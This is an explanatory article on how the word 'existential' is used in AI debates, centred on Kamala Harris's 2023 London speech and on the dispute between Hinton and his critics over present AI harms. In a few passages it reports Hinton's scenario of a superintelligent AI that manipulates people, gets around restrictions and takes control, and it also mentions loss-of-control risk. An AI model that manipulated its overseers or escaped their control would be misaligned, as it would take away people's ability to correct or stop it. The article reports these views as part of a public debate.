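# Calling present AI harms "existential": Kamala Harris's 2023 London speech and the dispute over the word

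## What did "existential" mean before it was applied to present AI harms?

On 1 November 2023, in a London speech about artificial intelligence (AI), then US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether the harms that AI systems already do to individuals, such as wrongful imprisonment, are not "existential" for those people. Philosophers and AI safety researchers had reserved the word for the end of humanity or the permanent loss of its potential, so her question was also about what the word means.

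"Existential" already had three senses in English. One is a technical term in the study of catastrophic risk, one is used in politics and security, and one comes from existentialist philosophy. They differ in whose existence is at stake (a person, group, institution or species) and in what has to happen to them.

### The technical sense

*Existential risk*, an entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term "existential risk". Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets this definition, but so does a future in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, under conditions that permanently prevent them from achieving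 most of their potential. Bloom and colleagues give permanent global totalitarianism as an example.

The adjective describes how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. Before the first atomic bomb was detonated, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the detonation as an existential risk of its time because nobody could then rule the outcome out. His list of existential risks included AI from the start. In a rough ranking of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, he put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

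Bostrom arrived at the category by sorting risks on a grid. One axis is scope, the size of the group at risk, and the other is how badly each member would be affected, which he called intensity in 2002 and severity in 2013. He treated probability as a third dimension but left it off the drawing. Victims can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it. A "terminal" harm kills them or irreversibly cripples them in a way that takes away most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to.

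| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

The death of one person therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand box of the scheme, along with permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The test for that box is nearly the same as the test for an existential risk: annihilation, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. They differ only in scope, and Bostrom calls only the global box "existential". He stipulates this ("I shall call these existential risks") and offers no argument that the loss is any less complete for the person in the crash.

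Bostrom wants a separate name for the risks at the top of his grid because people learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, over many occurrences, and they could not learn that way from a disaster that ends humanity. The label does not depend on how horrific a disaster is. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as endurable on the global scale, since humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom adds in parentheses that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups.

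Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised both the definition and the grid. The new definition covers "premature extinction" and the destruction of humanity's potential "for desirable future development", so anyone who applies it has to judge which futures are desirable. In the grid, "crushing" replaces "terminal" and means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The grid also gains two levels of scope above global: trans-generational, for harms to numerous generations, and pan-generational, for harms to all or almost all future generations. An existential risk must be at least crushing and at least pan-generational, so a crushing harm to everyone now alive would not qualify if later generations escaped it. One person's death, classed as personal and crushing, is four levels of scope below the existential box, compared with two in 2002.

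An intermediate version of the grid added a single row, "transgenerational", to the personal, local and global rows. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticized the addition because the other rows measure a harm's reach in space, while this one measures its reach in time. The complaint has some merit, because the extermination of a people is limited in space but permanent in time, and on an axis that mixes the two it has to be classed as local.

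Toby Ord, a philosopher who also works on these risks, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020). *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical study *Calamity Theory*, quotes his description of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's wording doesn't mention extinction separately, but extinction qualifies because it would leave humanity with no potential.

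### Why extinction has a category of its own

The case for setting the threshold so high draws heavily on a thought experiment that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater.

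Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. If only deaths count, they are right, since the first step kills 99 of every 100 people and the second kills one more. Parfit believed the second difference was "very much greater". He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war might still make the rest of that history possible, but human extinction would rule it out.

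Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the loss from an existential catastrophe leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. It assumes that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

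Bostrom states the assumptions behind the arithmetic: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life counts the same whether it already exists or is still to come. A reader who thinks that failing to create people deprives nobody of anything will reject the last assumption, which makes Parfit's second gap much smaller. (Researchers have since surveyed the public on versions of his comparison.) Such a reader can still accept the definition, using "existential risk" as the name for a class of outcomes while denying that preventing them should come before everything else.

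*Endgame Philosophy* calls Bostrom's threshold for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since genocide, the world wars and every other calamity in recorded history fall below it. It particularly objects to his remark that even the worst of these are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change.

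It also tries to turn Bostrom's definition against him. People who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good, and the second half of the definition describes a permanent constraint on what humanity can be. But that half requires the loss to be both permanent and drastic for humanity as a whole. Bostrom evidently thinks the destruction of one people does not reach that level, while his critics think it can. The definition contains no measure that would settle the disagreement.

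### The political sense

In ordinary political speech, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of a named thing, such as a state, a company or a democracy. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a theory around this usage in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School of security studies. They call the named thing the "referent object". *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, a later article on the theory, quotes their definition of referent objects: things that people see as "existentially threatened" and that have "a legitimate claim to survival".

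In the political sense, many kinds of thing can face an existential threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer with page references to the 1998 book, lists sovereignty, forms of government, whole economies, single industries, nations, religious communities, the planet's climate and individual local species. A scholar of this school could therefore write of an existential threat to a trade without stretching the word, though at least in theory the trade's survival would have to be in doubt.

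For the Copenhagen School, calling something an existential threat is an act as well as a description. A person with authority, such as a minister, declares that a referent object (the thing to be protected) faces destruction. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, emergency measures outside the normal rules become legitimate. The school calls this process "securitization" and a declaration that has not yet been accepted a "securitizing move". *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* argues that such a declaration can warn whoever is behind the threat and promise protection to the referent object.

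The number of deaths does not determine which dangers get this treatment. Critical Legal Thinking notes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks. Societies accept traffic deaths as a given, while governments since 11 September 2001 have used the threat of terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. A speaker's demands therefore indicate what they mean by "existential" in this sense.

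Security scholars were already disputing in the 1990s whether one person can be a referent object. In its 1994 *Human Development Report*, the United Nations Development Programme argued for "human security", which starts from people's safety in their daily lives and includes their income, health and food. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept to collectives and distinguished their approach from work that treats the individual as the true reference for security.

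Dictionary.com named "existential" its word of the year on 2 December 2019, in *Dictionary.com Names "Existential" 2019 Word of the Year* (2019), which is some evidence of how far the word had spread outside universities. The accompanying article, *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019), reports that searches for the word rose by over 179% around a February town hall at which Bernie Sanders called climate change "an existential crisis", and by over 1,000% in June, when Joe Biden said that President Donald Trump was "literally an existential threat to America". The article also quotes Michel Barnier, the European Union's Brexit negotiator, on an existential crisis in the United Kingdom, and Mark Zuckerberg on Senator Elizabeth Warren's call to break up companies such as Facebook, but none of its examples concerns AI.

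The search figures are limited evidence, because people look up words they are unsure of and a percentage without a baseline is hard to interpret. The quotations are better evidence, because they come from prominent speakers who expected a general audience to understand them. They also suggest that the political sense of the word had already loosened. Breaking up Facebook would have changed what the company was without necessarily destroying its services, and Biden, on Dictionary.com's reading, was complaining that Trump was undermining the country's core values. In both cases, the company or country might have survived in a form the speaker no longer recognized.

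On climate change, this usage had moved far from Bostrom's. His 2002 paper classes moderate global warming as a global but endurable risk, and only runaway warming appears on its list of ways to go extinct. Sanders and Bostrom might have agreed on every forecast and still disagreed about whether to call climate change existential.

### The existentialist sense

Dictionary.com's second definition concerns the nature of human existence as shaped by "the individual's freely made choices". This sense dates from the early 1900s, about two centuries after the literal one, and is tied to existentialism, the philosophy that each person is responsible for giving their own life meaning. In everyday English, it appears mostly in the phrase "existential crisis". The article's example is Forky from *Toy Story 4*, a plastic spork that a child has turned into a toy. Forky insists it is rubbish and does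 not know what it is for.

Here the word usually applies to one individual, whose survival need not be in question. That person can lose meaning or agency (the power to make choices that shape their own life).

*Endgame Philosophy* draws partly on a related idea from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, that a regime can permanently shut some people out of political life. The chapter concludes that to lose one's political being "is to lose one's existential condition", which can happen to someone who is still alive. Bostrom could accept all of this without changing his grid, because a claim about what makes a life human is compatible with a claim about which disasters would end or cripple the species. The two claims conflict only if both sides insist on using the word "existential".

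### The safety camp and the ethics camp

Writers on AI often divide the people who study its dangers into two loosely defined groups. The "safety camp" consists of researchers and advocates who worry mainly about catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI. Its vocabulary was strongly influenced by Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks. The "ethics camp" consists of those who worry mainly about discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power. Much of their work concerns present harms, the injuries that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as wrongful arrests and denied benefits. Many people belong to both camps or to neither. An engineer may test the same model for racial bias and for help with building weapons, and a union organizer who fears for her members' jobs may not identify with either camp.

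## What did Kamala Harris say in London, and why there?

Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London from 1:44 to 1:59 p.m., before about 250 guests from companies, universities, civil society and foreign governments. The times and head count come from *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), notes by a reporter who covered the event on behalf of other news outlets. About fifty miles to the north, ministers, AI executives and researchers were meeting at Bletchley Park for the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted.

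### The passage

Harris's *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) first describes what AI might do for medicine, farming and the climate. She then warned that AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these the "existential threats of AI" because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She called them profound and said they demand global action, but added that there are other threats "that are currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential".

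Harris gave four examples, each as a question ending with "is that not existential for" somebody or something. One was about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI.

| What happens | AI's part in it | Existential for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A senior loses his healthcare plan | A faulty algorithm | "him" |
| An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit photographs | The photographs are deepfakes | "her" |
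| A young father goes to prison wrongfully | Biased facial recognition | "his family" |
| People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction | A flood of AI-enabled false information | "democracy" |

Harris said that anyone defining AI safety must therefore consider and address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. She said AI would be "truly safe" only if governments and others managed all these dangers.

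### What the wording commits her to

Because Harris said "feel" rather than "are", her sentence describes what people experience and leaves open whether the threat would end anything. The wording was prepared in advance, since the same words appear in the excerpts that reporters received before she spoke, as Bilbassy-Charters shows. In a White House background note sent with the excerpts, an unnamed official drew the same distinction, writing that catastrophic risks "are existential to humanity", while the harms of the moment "can feel existential to individuals". The official added that Harris had often asked of AI, "existential to whom?"

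Her four questions make a stronger claim. In each, she asks rhetorically whether the harm *is* existential, implying that it is. Because she moved from "feel" to "is" within a few sentences, people who disagree about what she claimed can all quote her accurately. The word "for" still limits the claim, since a harm may be existential for one man without being existential for humanity. Harris did not suggest that the two are equally large.

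The referent, or thing at stake, changes across Harris's four questions. In the first two, it is the person harmed. In the third, the father is in prison, but Harris asks about his family, who have lost him and perhaps his income. In the fourth, it is democracy. Only the fourth question fits easily within the Copenhagen School's political sense of "existential threat". The first two are closer to "human security" because the referent is a single person.

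The fourth question is also an odd fit for a list of harms that are already happening. A false arrest or a cancelled health plan happens to a particular person at a particular time, whereas a world in which people cannot tell fact from fiction is a condition that might or might not come about. Harris described all four harms in the present tense and named no real case of any of them. She also did not say how badly each one ends. For example, the man who loses his health plan might get it back on appeal, or he might die first.

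AI's role also differs among the examples. The healthcare algorithm and the facial recognition system make mistakes, while the deepfake works as the abuser intends. Better testing could help the patient and the prisoner but would do little for the woman, who needs protection from her abuser. The examples are related by what the victims stand to lose rather than by a common technical cause.

Harris could have defined AI safety as she did without using the word "existential". To include wrongful imprisonment among the things AI safety should prevent, she only needed to show that it is serious and that AI contributes to it. The word makes her argument more forceful because it is the most alarming adjective in the debate, and she no longer reserves it for catastrophic risks. But her phrase "full spectrum" includes all these risks without ranking them or giving a rule for dividing money or attention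 between a bioweapon and a biased algorithm. Someone could accept every item on her list and still put extinction first.

### A loose upper category

The large-scale dangers Harris named are less extreme than the doomsday that news summaries of the speech tend to contrast with her everyday harms. A bioweapon that endangered "the lives of millions" would be an enormous crime, but ten million deaths would be about one person in 800 worldwide. That is well below Bostrom's threshold, which even Parfit's war that kills 99% of people might not reach. An engineered disease could conceivably kill everyone, and Harris's explanation that such threats "could endanger the very existence of humanity" allows for this, but the millions she mentioned are far fewer. It is harder to see how a cyberattack alone would end the species.

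Harris attributed the label to others ("often referred to as"), as did the background note, which used "catastrophic" and "existential" for one set of threats. So the word had already lost its technical sense before she mentioned the man without a healthcare plan. She contrasted individual harms with mass-casualty misuse of AI, which includes a few routes to extinction and many disasters that people would survive.

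Both of her examples also involve people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention the risk that people could permanently lose control of AI systems, which researchers in the safety camp regard as a central way advanced AI might end humanity. Sunak had raised that risk six days earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He called it an "unlikely but extreme" possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but he told listeners not to lose sleep over it. When Harris arrived at Bletchley Park the day after her speech, she ignored a shouted question about whether AI would "exterminate us", according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023). Politicians ignore most shouted questions, so that alone is weak evidence, but she probably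 chose to leave loss of control out of her prepared speech.

Job loss is missing too, and nobody in her four questions loses work. Harris mentioned "workers' rights" once, while announcing a donation, and "livelihoods" once, in a remark that AI developed in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere. A union leader had raised the fear of job loss with her in July, and the background note listed workers first among the groups that past technological change had left behind.

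### How "feel" dropped out

The National (2023) kept the hedge, reporting that losing access to health care or being wrongly imprisoned would "feel existential" for those affected. *The New York Times* dropped it from its headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". This report takes the headline from a White House release, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, which recommended the article and three others to reporters, so her staff evidently did not mind the stronger version.

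Harris went further on 2 November, when she told reporters at Bletchley Park that people should define existential threats by whom they may harm as well as by what they are, so that the definition "may differ depending on who is involved" (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, 2023). This is a claim about what the word means, rather than how a threat feels. If she is right, the word has no fixed referent, and speakers have to supply one each time they use it. A reporter then said she had called AI-generated disinformation "an existential threat to democracy". She did not correct the paraphrase, but in her answer she used a milder phrase, calling false information "one of the greatest threats to democracy".

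The meaning of "full spectrum" also shifted slightly. In a note that Green passed on that day, a White House official explained it as threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy", which dropped humanity as a whole from the list. One line in a briefing note is thin evidence of a change in policy, but it suggests that her office most wanted delegates to hear about threats smaller than those to all of humanity.

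### The embassy and the summit

*Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance*, published by Becker's, placed the speech at Sunak's summit, an understandable mistake that hides why the location mattered. Harris spoke at the embassy, where she could choose her guests and her subject, and the White House streamed the speech live. At the summit the next day, she joined two sessions on an agenda her host had set. Reporters could see only the opening of the first, when she did not speak, and none of the second.

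The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited that agenda mainly to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and each country's own policies were the best places to deal with them.

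The same introduction also defined AI safety about as broadly as Harris proposed. The definition covered harms "caused to individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally", whether physical, psychological or economic. Sunak had also promised that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Officially, the two governments hardly disagreed about what AI safety covers, but they did disagree about which parts of it deserved a gathering of world leaders.

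On Monday 30 October, two days before Harris's speech, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which gave her a new policy to present in London. The order set standards for AI safety and security and also dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers, according to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris told her audience that AI developers would have to submit safety test results to the government, and that a new national programme would collect reports of unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. Sunak, by contrast, had said in his own speech that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

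Some people in Britain suspected that Harris was trying to upstage Sunak. Reuters (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks*, reported that executives and lawmakers had questioned the timing, and that Harris had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, which might force some of them to leave Bletchley Park early. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters that an American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, though "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early". Sunak received Harris at Downing Street that evening and called her speech "incredibly significant".

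### What she announced

The main new body was the United States AI Safety Institute. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Its initial tasks covered both ends of her spectrum of AI risks. Staff would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content and preventing algorithmic discrimination.

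The administration also published draft rules for the federal government's use of AI. Agencies would have to assess a system's impact, monitor its risks, consult the public and give people a way to appeal harms it causes. These rules came closest to helping the people in Harris's questions, since they covered health, federal benefits and law enforcement. They would not have applied to a private insurer or a local police force just because it used similar software.

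Harris announced that 30 countries had joined a political declaration on military AI that the United States first made in February 2023. Its norms include compliance with international humanitarian law, legal review, rigorous testing and proper training for users. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

Ten philanthropic foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Open Society, had committed more than $200 million in response to her call. They planned to coordinate grants around five aims: protecting democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, helping workers through changes that AI brings, transparency and accountability, and international rules. The fact sheet gives no breakdown of the money.

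Harris's remedies were standards, impact assessments, grants, voluntary commitments from companies and, eventually, a law from Congress. She also pointed out that existing consumer protection and privacy laws applied to AI companies. She wanted these harms to get more attention through ordinary politics, and asked for none of the emergency measures that the Copenhagen School associates with talk of existential threats. This gives some reason to read "existential" in the speech as a claim about how much the harms matter to those who suffer them, rather than as a call to suspend the usual rules.

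### Was the passage deliberate?

Harris had been gathering this material for months. On 12 July 2023 she met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups in her ceremonial office. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists ten participants, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Liz Shuler of the union federation AFL-CIO, Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and the head of AARP, which represents older Americans. They told her about seniors targeted by scammers using AI, women who missed out on job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them.

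The London speech again uses a senior and a woman as examples, but with different harms, and it leaves out the warehouse worker. Some of the new harms had also come up in July. CyberScoop reported that participants discussed deepfakes, and Wiley told theGrio about a study that found racial bias in healthcare algorithms (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023). Harris said at the meeting that she wanted to think about AI's effect on "our systems of justice". This makes it unlikely that the four questions were invented at the last minute, though it doesn't prove that the July guests supplied them.

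It also makes the omission of job loss more noticeable. Shuler told theGrio that she had described members' fear of being replaced by AI. She was particularly worried about Black workers because officials were talking about using AI to make government "more efficient", and government jobs have been a route into the middle class for Black workers.

Harris also heard the strategic argument in July, when Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned her that attention to generative AI or "the long term risks of highly capable models" could distract from what AI was already doing to Americans. In her remarks, which she published as *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023), Givens asked the administration to keep working on those harms "even as you address other AI issues too". The London passage has the same structure, but Givens did not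 call the harms existential. Other critics had done so before Harris did.

On 31 October, the day before the speech, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Sara Jacobs and about 20 fellow Democrats wrote to Harris. *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Ed Markey Urge VP Kamala Harris* (2023), from Jacobs's office, quotes them calling global security risks "an important priority" and asking her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. They wanted her to stress how algorithmic decisions affect people's access to housing, credit, jobs and education, and their treatment in the criminal justice system.

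The dates make it very unlikely that the letter led Harris to propose an inclusive definition the next day. Her press secretary had announced a "major policy speech" on 26 October, in Allen's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023). By early afternoon on the 31st, Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, had already reported the "full spectrum" line and quoted a White House official explaining it. The letter is better evidence that members of her party in Congress wanted the same thing and would support her in saying it.

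White House officials confirmed to Politico on the day of the speech that Harris had deliberately included present harms. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that supported Harris's work on AI, later reprinted the article by Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024). Daniels and Manancourt described the speech as "a gentle rebuke" to a summit preoccupied with risks that had not yet materialised. Aides told them that she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one official said. Harris had also pressed colleagues since June for a timetable for the executive order, so that she would have a finished one to show.

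These officials were anonymous and had reason to make their boss look purposeful. Their account is credible mainly because of the background note, written before the speech. In it, someone in the White House complained of "many voices" who wanted an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and said that Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for attention to other harms as well.

### Clifford's reply

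Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, denied that it was neglecting immediate dangers. He told reporters at Bletchley Park that the split between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", according to the same Politico article. He said companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones, and that "these are near term risks".

Clifford had a point about timing. If dangerous models might arrive within a year or two, "long-term" is a poor name for what they could do, and the cyberattacks and bioweapons in Harris's speech were not distant prospects either. But Harris was asking whose losses count as a matter of AI safety, including those of a man imprisoned because of a faulty face match, and the timing of other dangers doesn't settle that. Clifford could have answered her more directly by pointing to the summit's programme. On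 the first day, one of the four roundtables on risk covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality, according to the UK government's other *AI Safety Summit* page (2023), and Markey and Jacobs had praised its inclusion. The other three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control.

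## Which critics had already called harms to individuals existential?

Six months before Harris asked her four questions, two former Google employees publicly disagreed about whether the harms AI already causes are existential. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known as "the Godfather of AI", who had just resigned to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 2 May 2023 he told Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) that machines much smarter than people might learn to manipulate them and take control.

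Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had supported earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. She co-led Google's Ethical AI group until 2020, when she and the company clashed over a paper warning that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, repeat the prejudices in their training text. (Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Hinton replied that the whistleblowers' concerns were different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

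That phrase treats "existential" as a matter of degree. By Bostrom's definition, a risk either threatens humanity's whole future or it doesn't, so biased text would not be existential at all. Hinton was answering off the cuff, and he may have meant "less serious". Later in the interview he made clear whose existence he meant, saying of an AI takeover that "we're all in the same boat". He thought this gave the United States and China a reason to cooperate, as they might to avoid a nuclear war.

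### Existential to whom?

Meredith Whittaker answered Hinton within days, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organized Google employees against a Pentagon contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the Signal messaging app. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that AI's present harms are existential, when they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me". She imagined the speaker as a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI companies, who worries about a superintelligence mainly because men like him would no longer be the most powerful entities in the world.

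In her paraphrase, Whittaker argues that anyone who calls a threat "existential" should say to whom. Harris, according to her staff, often asked the same question about AI, though she may have arrived at it on her own. Whittaker also guesses at Hinton's motive. This guess is weaker, since he had just given up a senior job to issue his warning, and even a selfish fear can be well founded.

Whittaker also thought the fear was unfounded. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and said people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's scenario doesn't require consciousness. He had told CNN that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around restrictions by manipulating people into doing what it wants. Those people would presumably include anyone responsible for unplugging the servers.

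Whittaker made the argument more carefully in an interview with Slate, which Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length. She said that low-wage workers, minorities and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are already at risk. If society waits for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", she argued, it treats the dangers other people face as unimportant until that person faces them too. She said the structure of the argument for waiting implies this, even if nobody says it aloud. This version of her case doesn't depend on Hinton's motives, and it would hold even if AI really could kill everyone. She was less definite about the word "existential", saying that AI systems threaten these people's existence "or otherwise" shape and harm it.

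Someone in the safety camp could reply that Bostrom's definition gives the rich no special standing, since a disaster that killed every billionaire and spared everyone else would fall far short of his threshold. But the definition can produce the pattern Whittaker describes. A catastrophe that killed the poorest nine-tenths of humanity would probably not count as existential unless it also destroyed the survivors' prospects of rebuilding. Bostrom's criterion is the loss of humanity's future, which any group of survivors could carry on, rich or poor. Whittaker could still point out that the rich are more likely to survive.

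In August, Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by his remark. According to *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Rolling Stone India's reprint of the article, he answered that AI replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention. This time he left out "existentially" and specified that the threat was to humanity. That makes his claim harder to call selfish, since humanity includes everyone Whittaker was speaking for. The magazine was unconvinced and itself described the worsening of racism and sexism as "an existential concern".

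Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team, told the magazine that people who fear AI doom are often wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. This may well explain why different people notice different dangers, but whether machines could take over is a separate question.

Some of the anger at Hinton was about his conduct rather than his choice of word. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she and Gebru wrote the paper on language models, was upset that Hinton had not used his position to speak out when Gebru lost her job. Whittaker had not seen him at her rallies either. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case.

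He was still drawing a similar line in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he divided AI's dangers into misuse by people with bad intentions and the risk that the technology itself poses to humanity's future. He has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% once superintelligence exists. A false face match that sends an innocent man to jail fits neither category, because no machine has taken over and the people involved may have meant him no harm.

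### Buolamwini and the "excoded"

Joy Buolamwini studies errors of that kind. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI systems, and is best known for "Gender Shades", a study she wrote with Gebru. They tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men, according to Rolling Stone India.

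Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* came out on 31 October 2023, the day before Harris's speech. MIT Technology Review published an excerpt, *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Buolamwini, 2023), which discusses "x-risk", the safety camp's abbreviation for existential risk. Buolamwini doesn't believe that AI systems pose such a risk "as superintelligent agents". She writes that x-risk makes her think of people whom AI is harming now, and of "the risk and reality of being excoded".

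"Excoded" is her word for people harmed by AI systems. In her examples, a hospital's triage system leaves a patient without care, a clinical algorithm rules out an organ transplant, or a lender, employer or landlord turns someone away because of an automated score. She says all of these have happened.

Buolamwini connects the examples to existence partly by pointing out that AI can already kill. A self-driving car that fails to track pedestrians can run one over without being superintelligent. For the slower harms, she borrows the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, the harm that institutions and social structures do when they prevent people from meeting their fundamental needs. People who cannot get health care, housing or work may die years earlier than they otherwise would, and if automated decisions shut them out, AI systems "can kill us slowly".

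Galtung's idea explains why a refused loan belongs on the same list as a refused transplant. On Bostrom's grid, a refused loan is endurable and a refused transplant may be terminal, but the harm from several refusals can add up for one person. Buolamwini does not estimate how many lives are lost this way, or how much of the loss is due to AI rather than to lenders and landlords who would have said no anyway. In January 2024 she told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that being excoded means "being harmed by AI systems", which would cover trivial harms as well as fatal ones.

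She also argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". Safety researchers would disagree most sharply with this, because how large a harm could be doesn't depend on whether it has already happened. They may have more sympathy for her argument that companies could stop releasing their tools if they believe those tools could end humanity. Hinton had given one answer on CNN, where he said he hadn't signed a petition to halt AI work because people in China would continue if Americans stopped. But those who did sign were asking for something close to what she proposes.

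Two of Harris's examples resemble Buolamwini's. That summer, Buolamwini had attended a private roundtable with President Biden, where she described the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in 2020 because of facial recognition. In December she told the panel in WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023) that police arrested him in front of his two young daughters. Harris asked about the family of a wrongly imprisoned young father, who sounds rather like Williams. But she named nobody, and there were other such cases, including that of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she spent 11 hours in custody after a false match.

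On the panel, Buolamwini also cited a case similar to Harris's example of a senior who lost his healthcare plan. Patients' lawyers were suing the insurer UnitedHealthcare, alleging that its algorithm was wrong about 90% of claims. The allegation is unproven, but it shows that Harris's example was not far-fetched.

A podcast title paired "existential" with "bias" before Harris spoke. Buolamwini was the guest on the Center for Humane Technology's episode of 26 October 2023, *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, which also has a page titled *Why AI Bias is Existential with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*. The producers probably chose the titles, so they are weak evidence of how she herself used the word at the time.

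### Whose world is ending?

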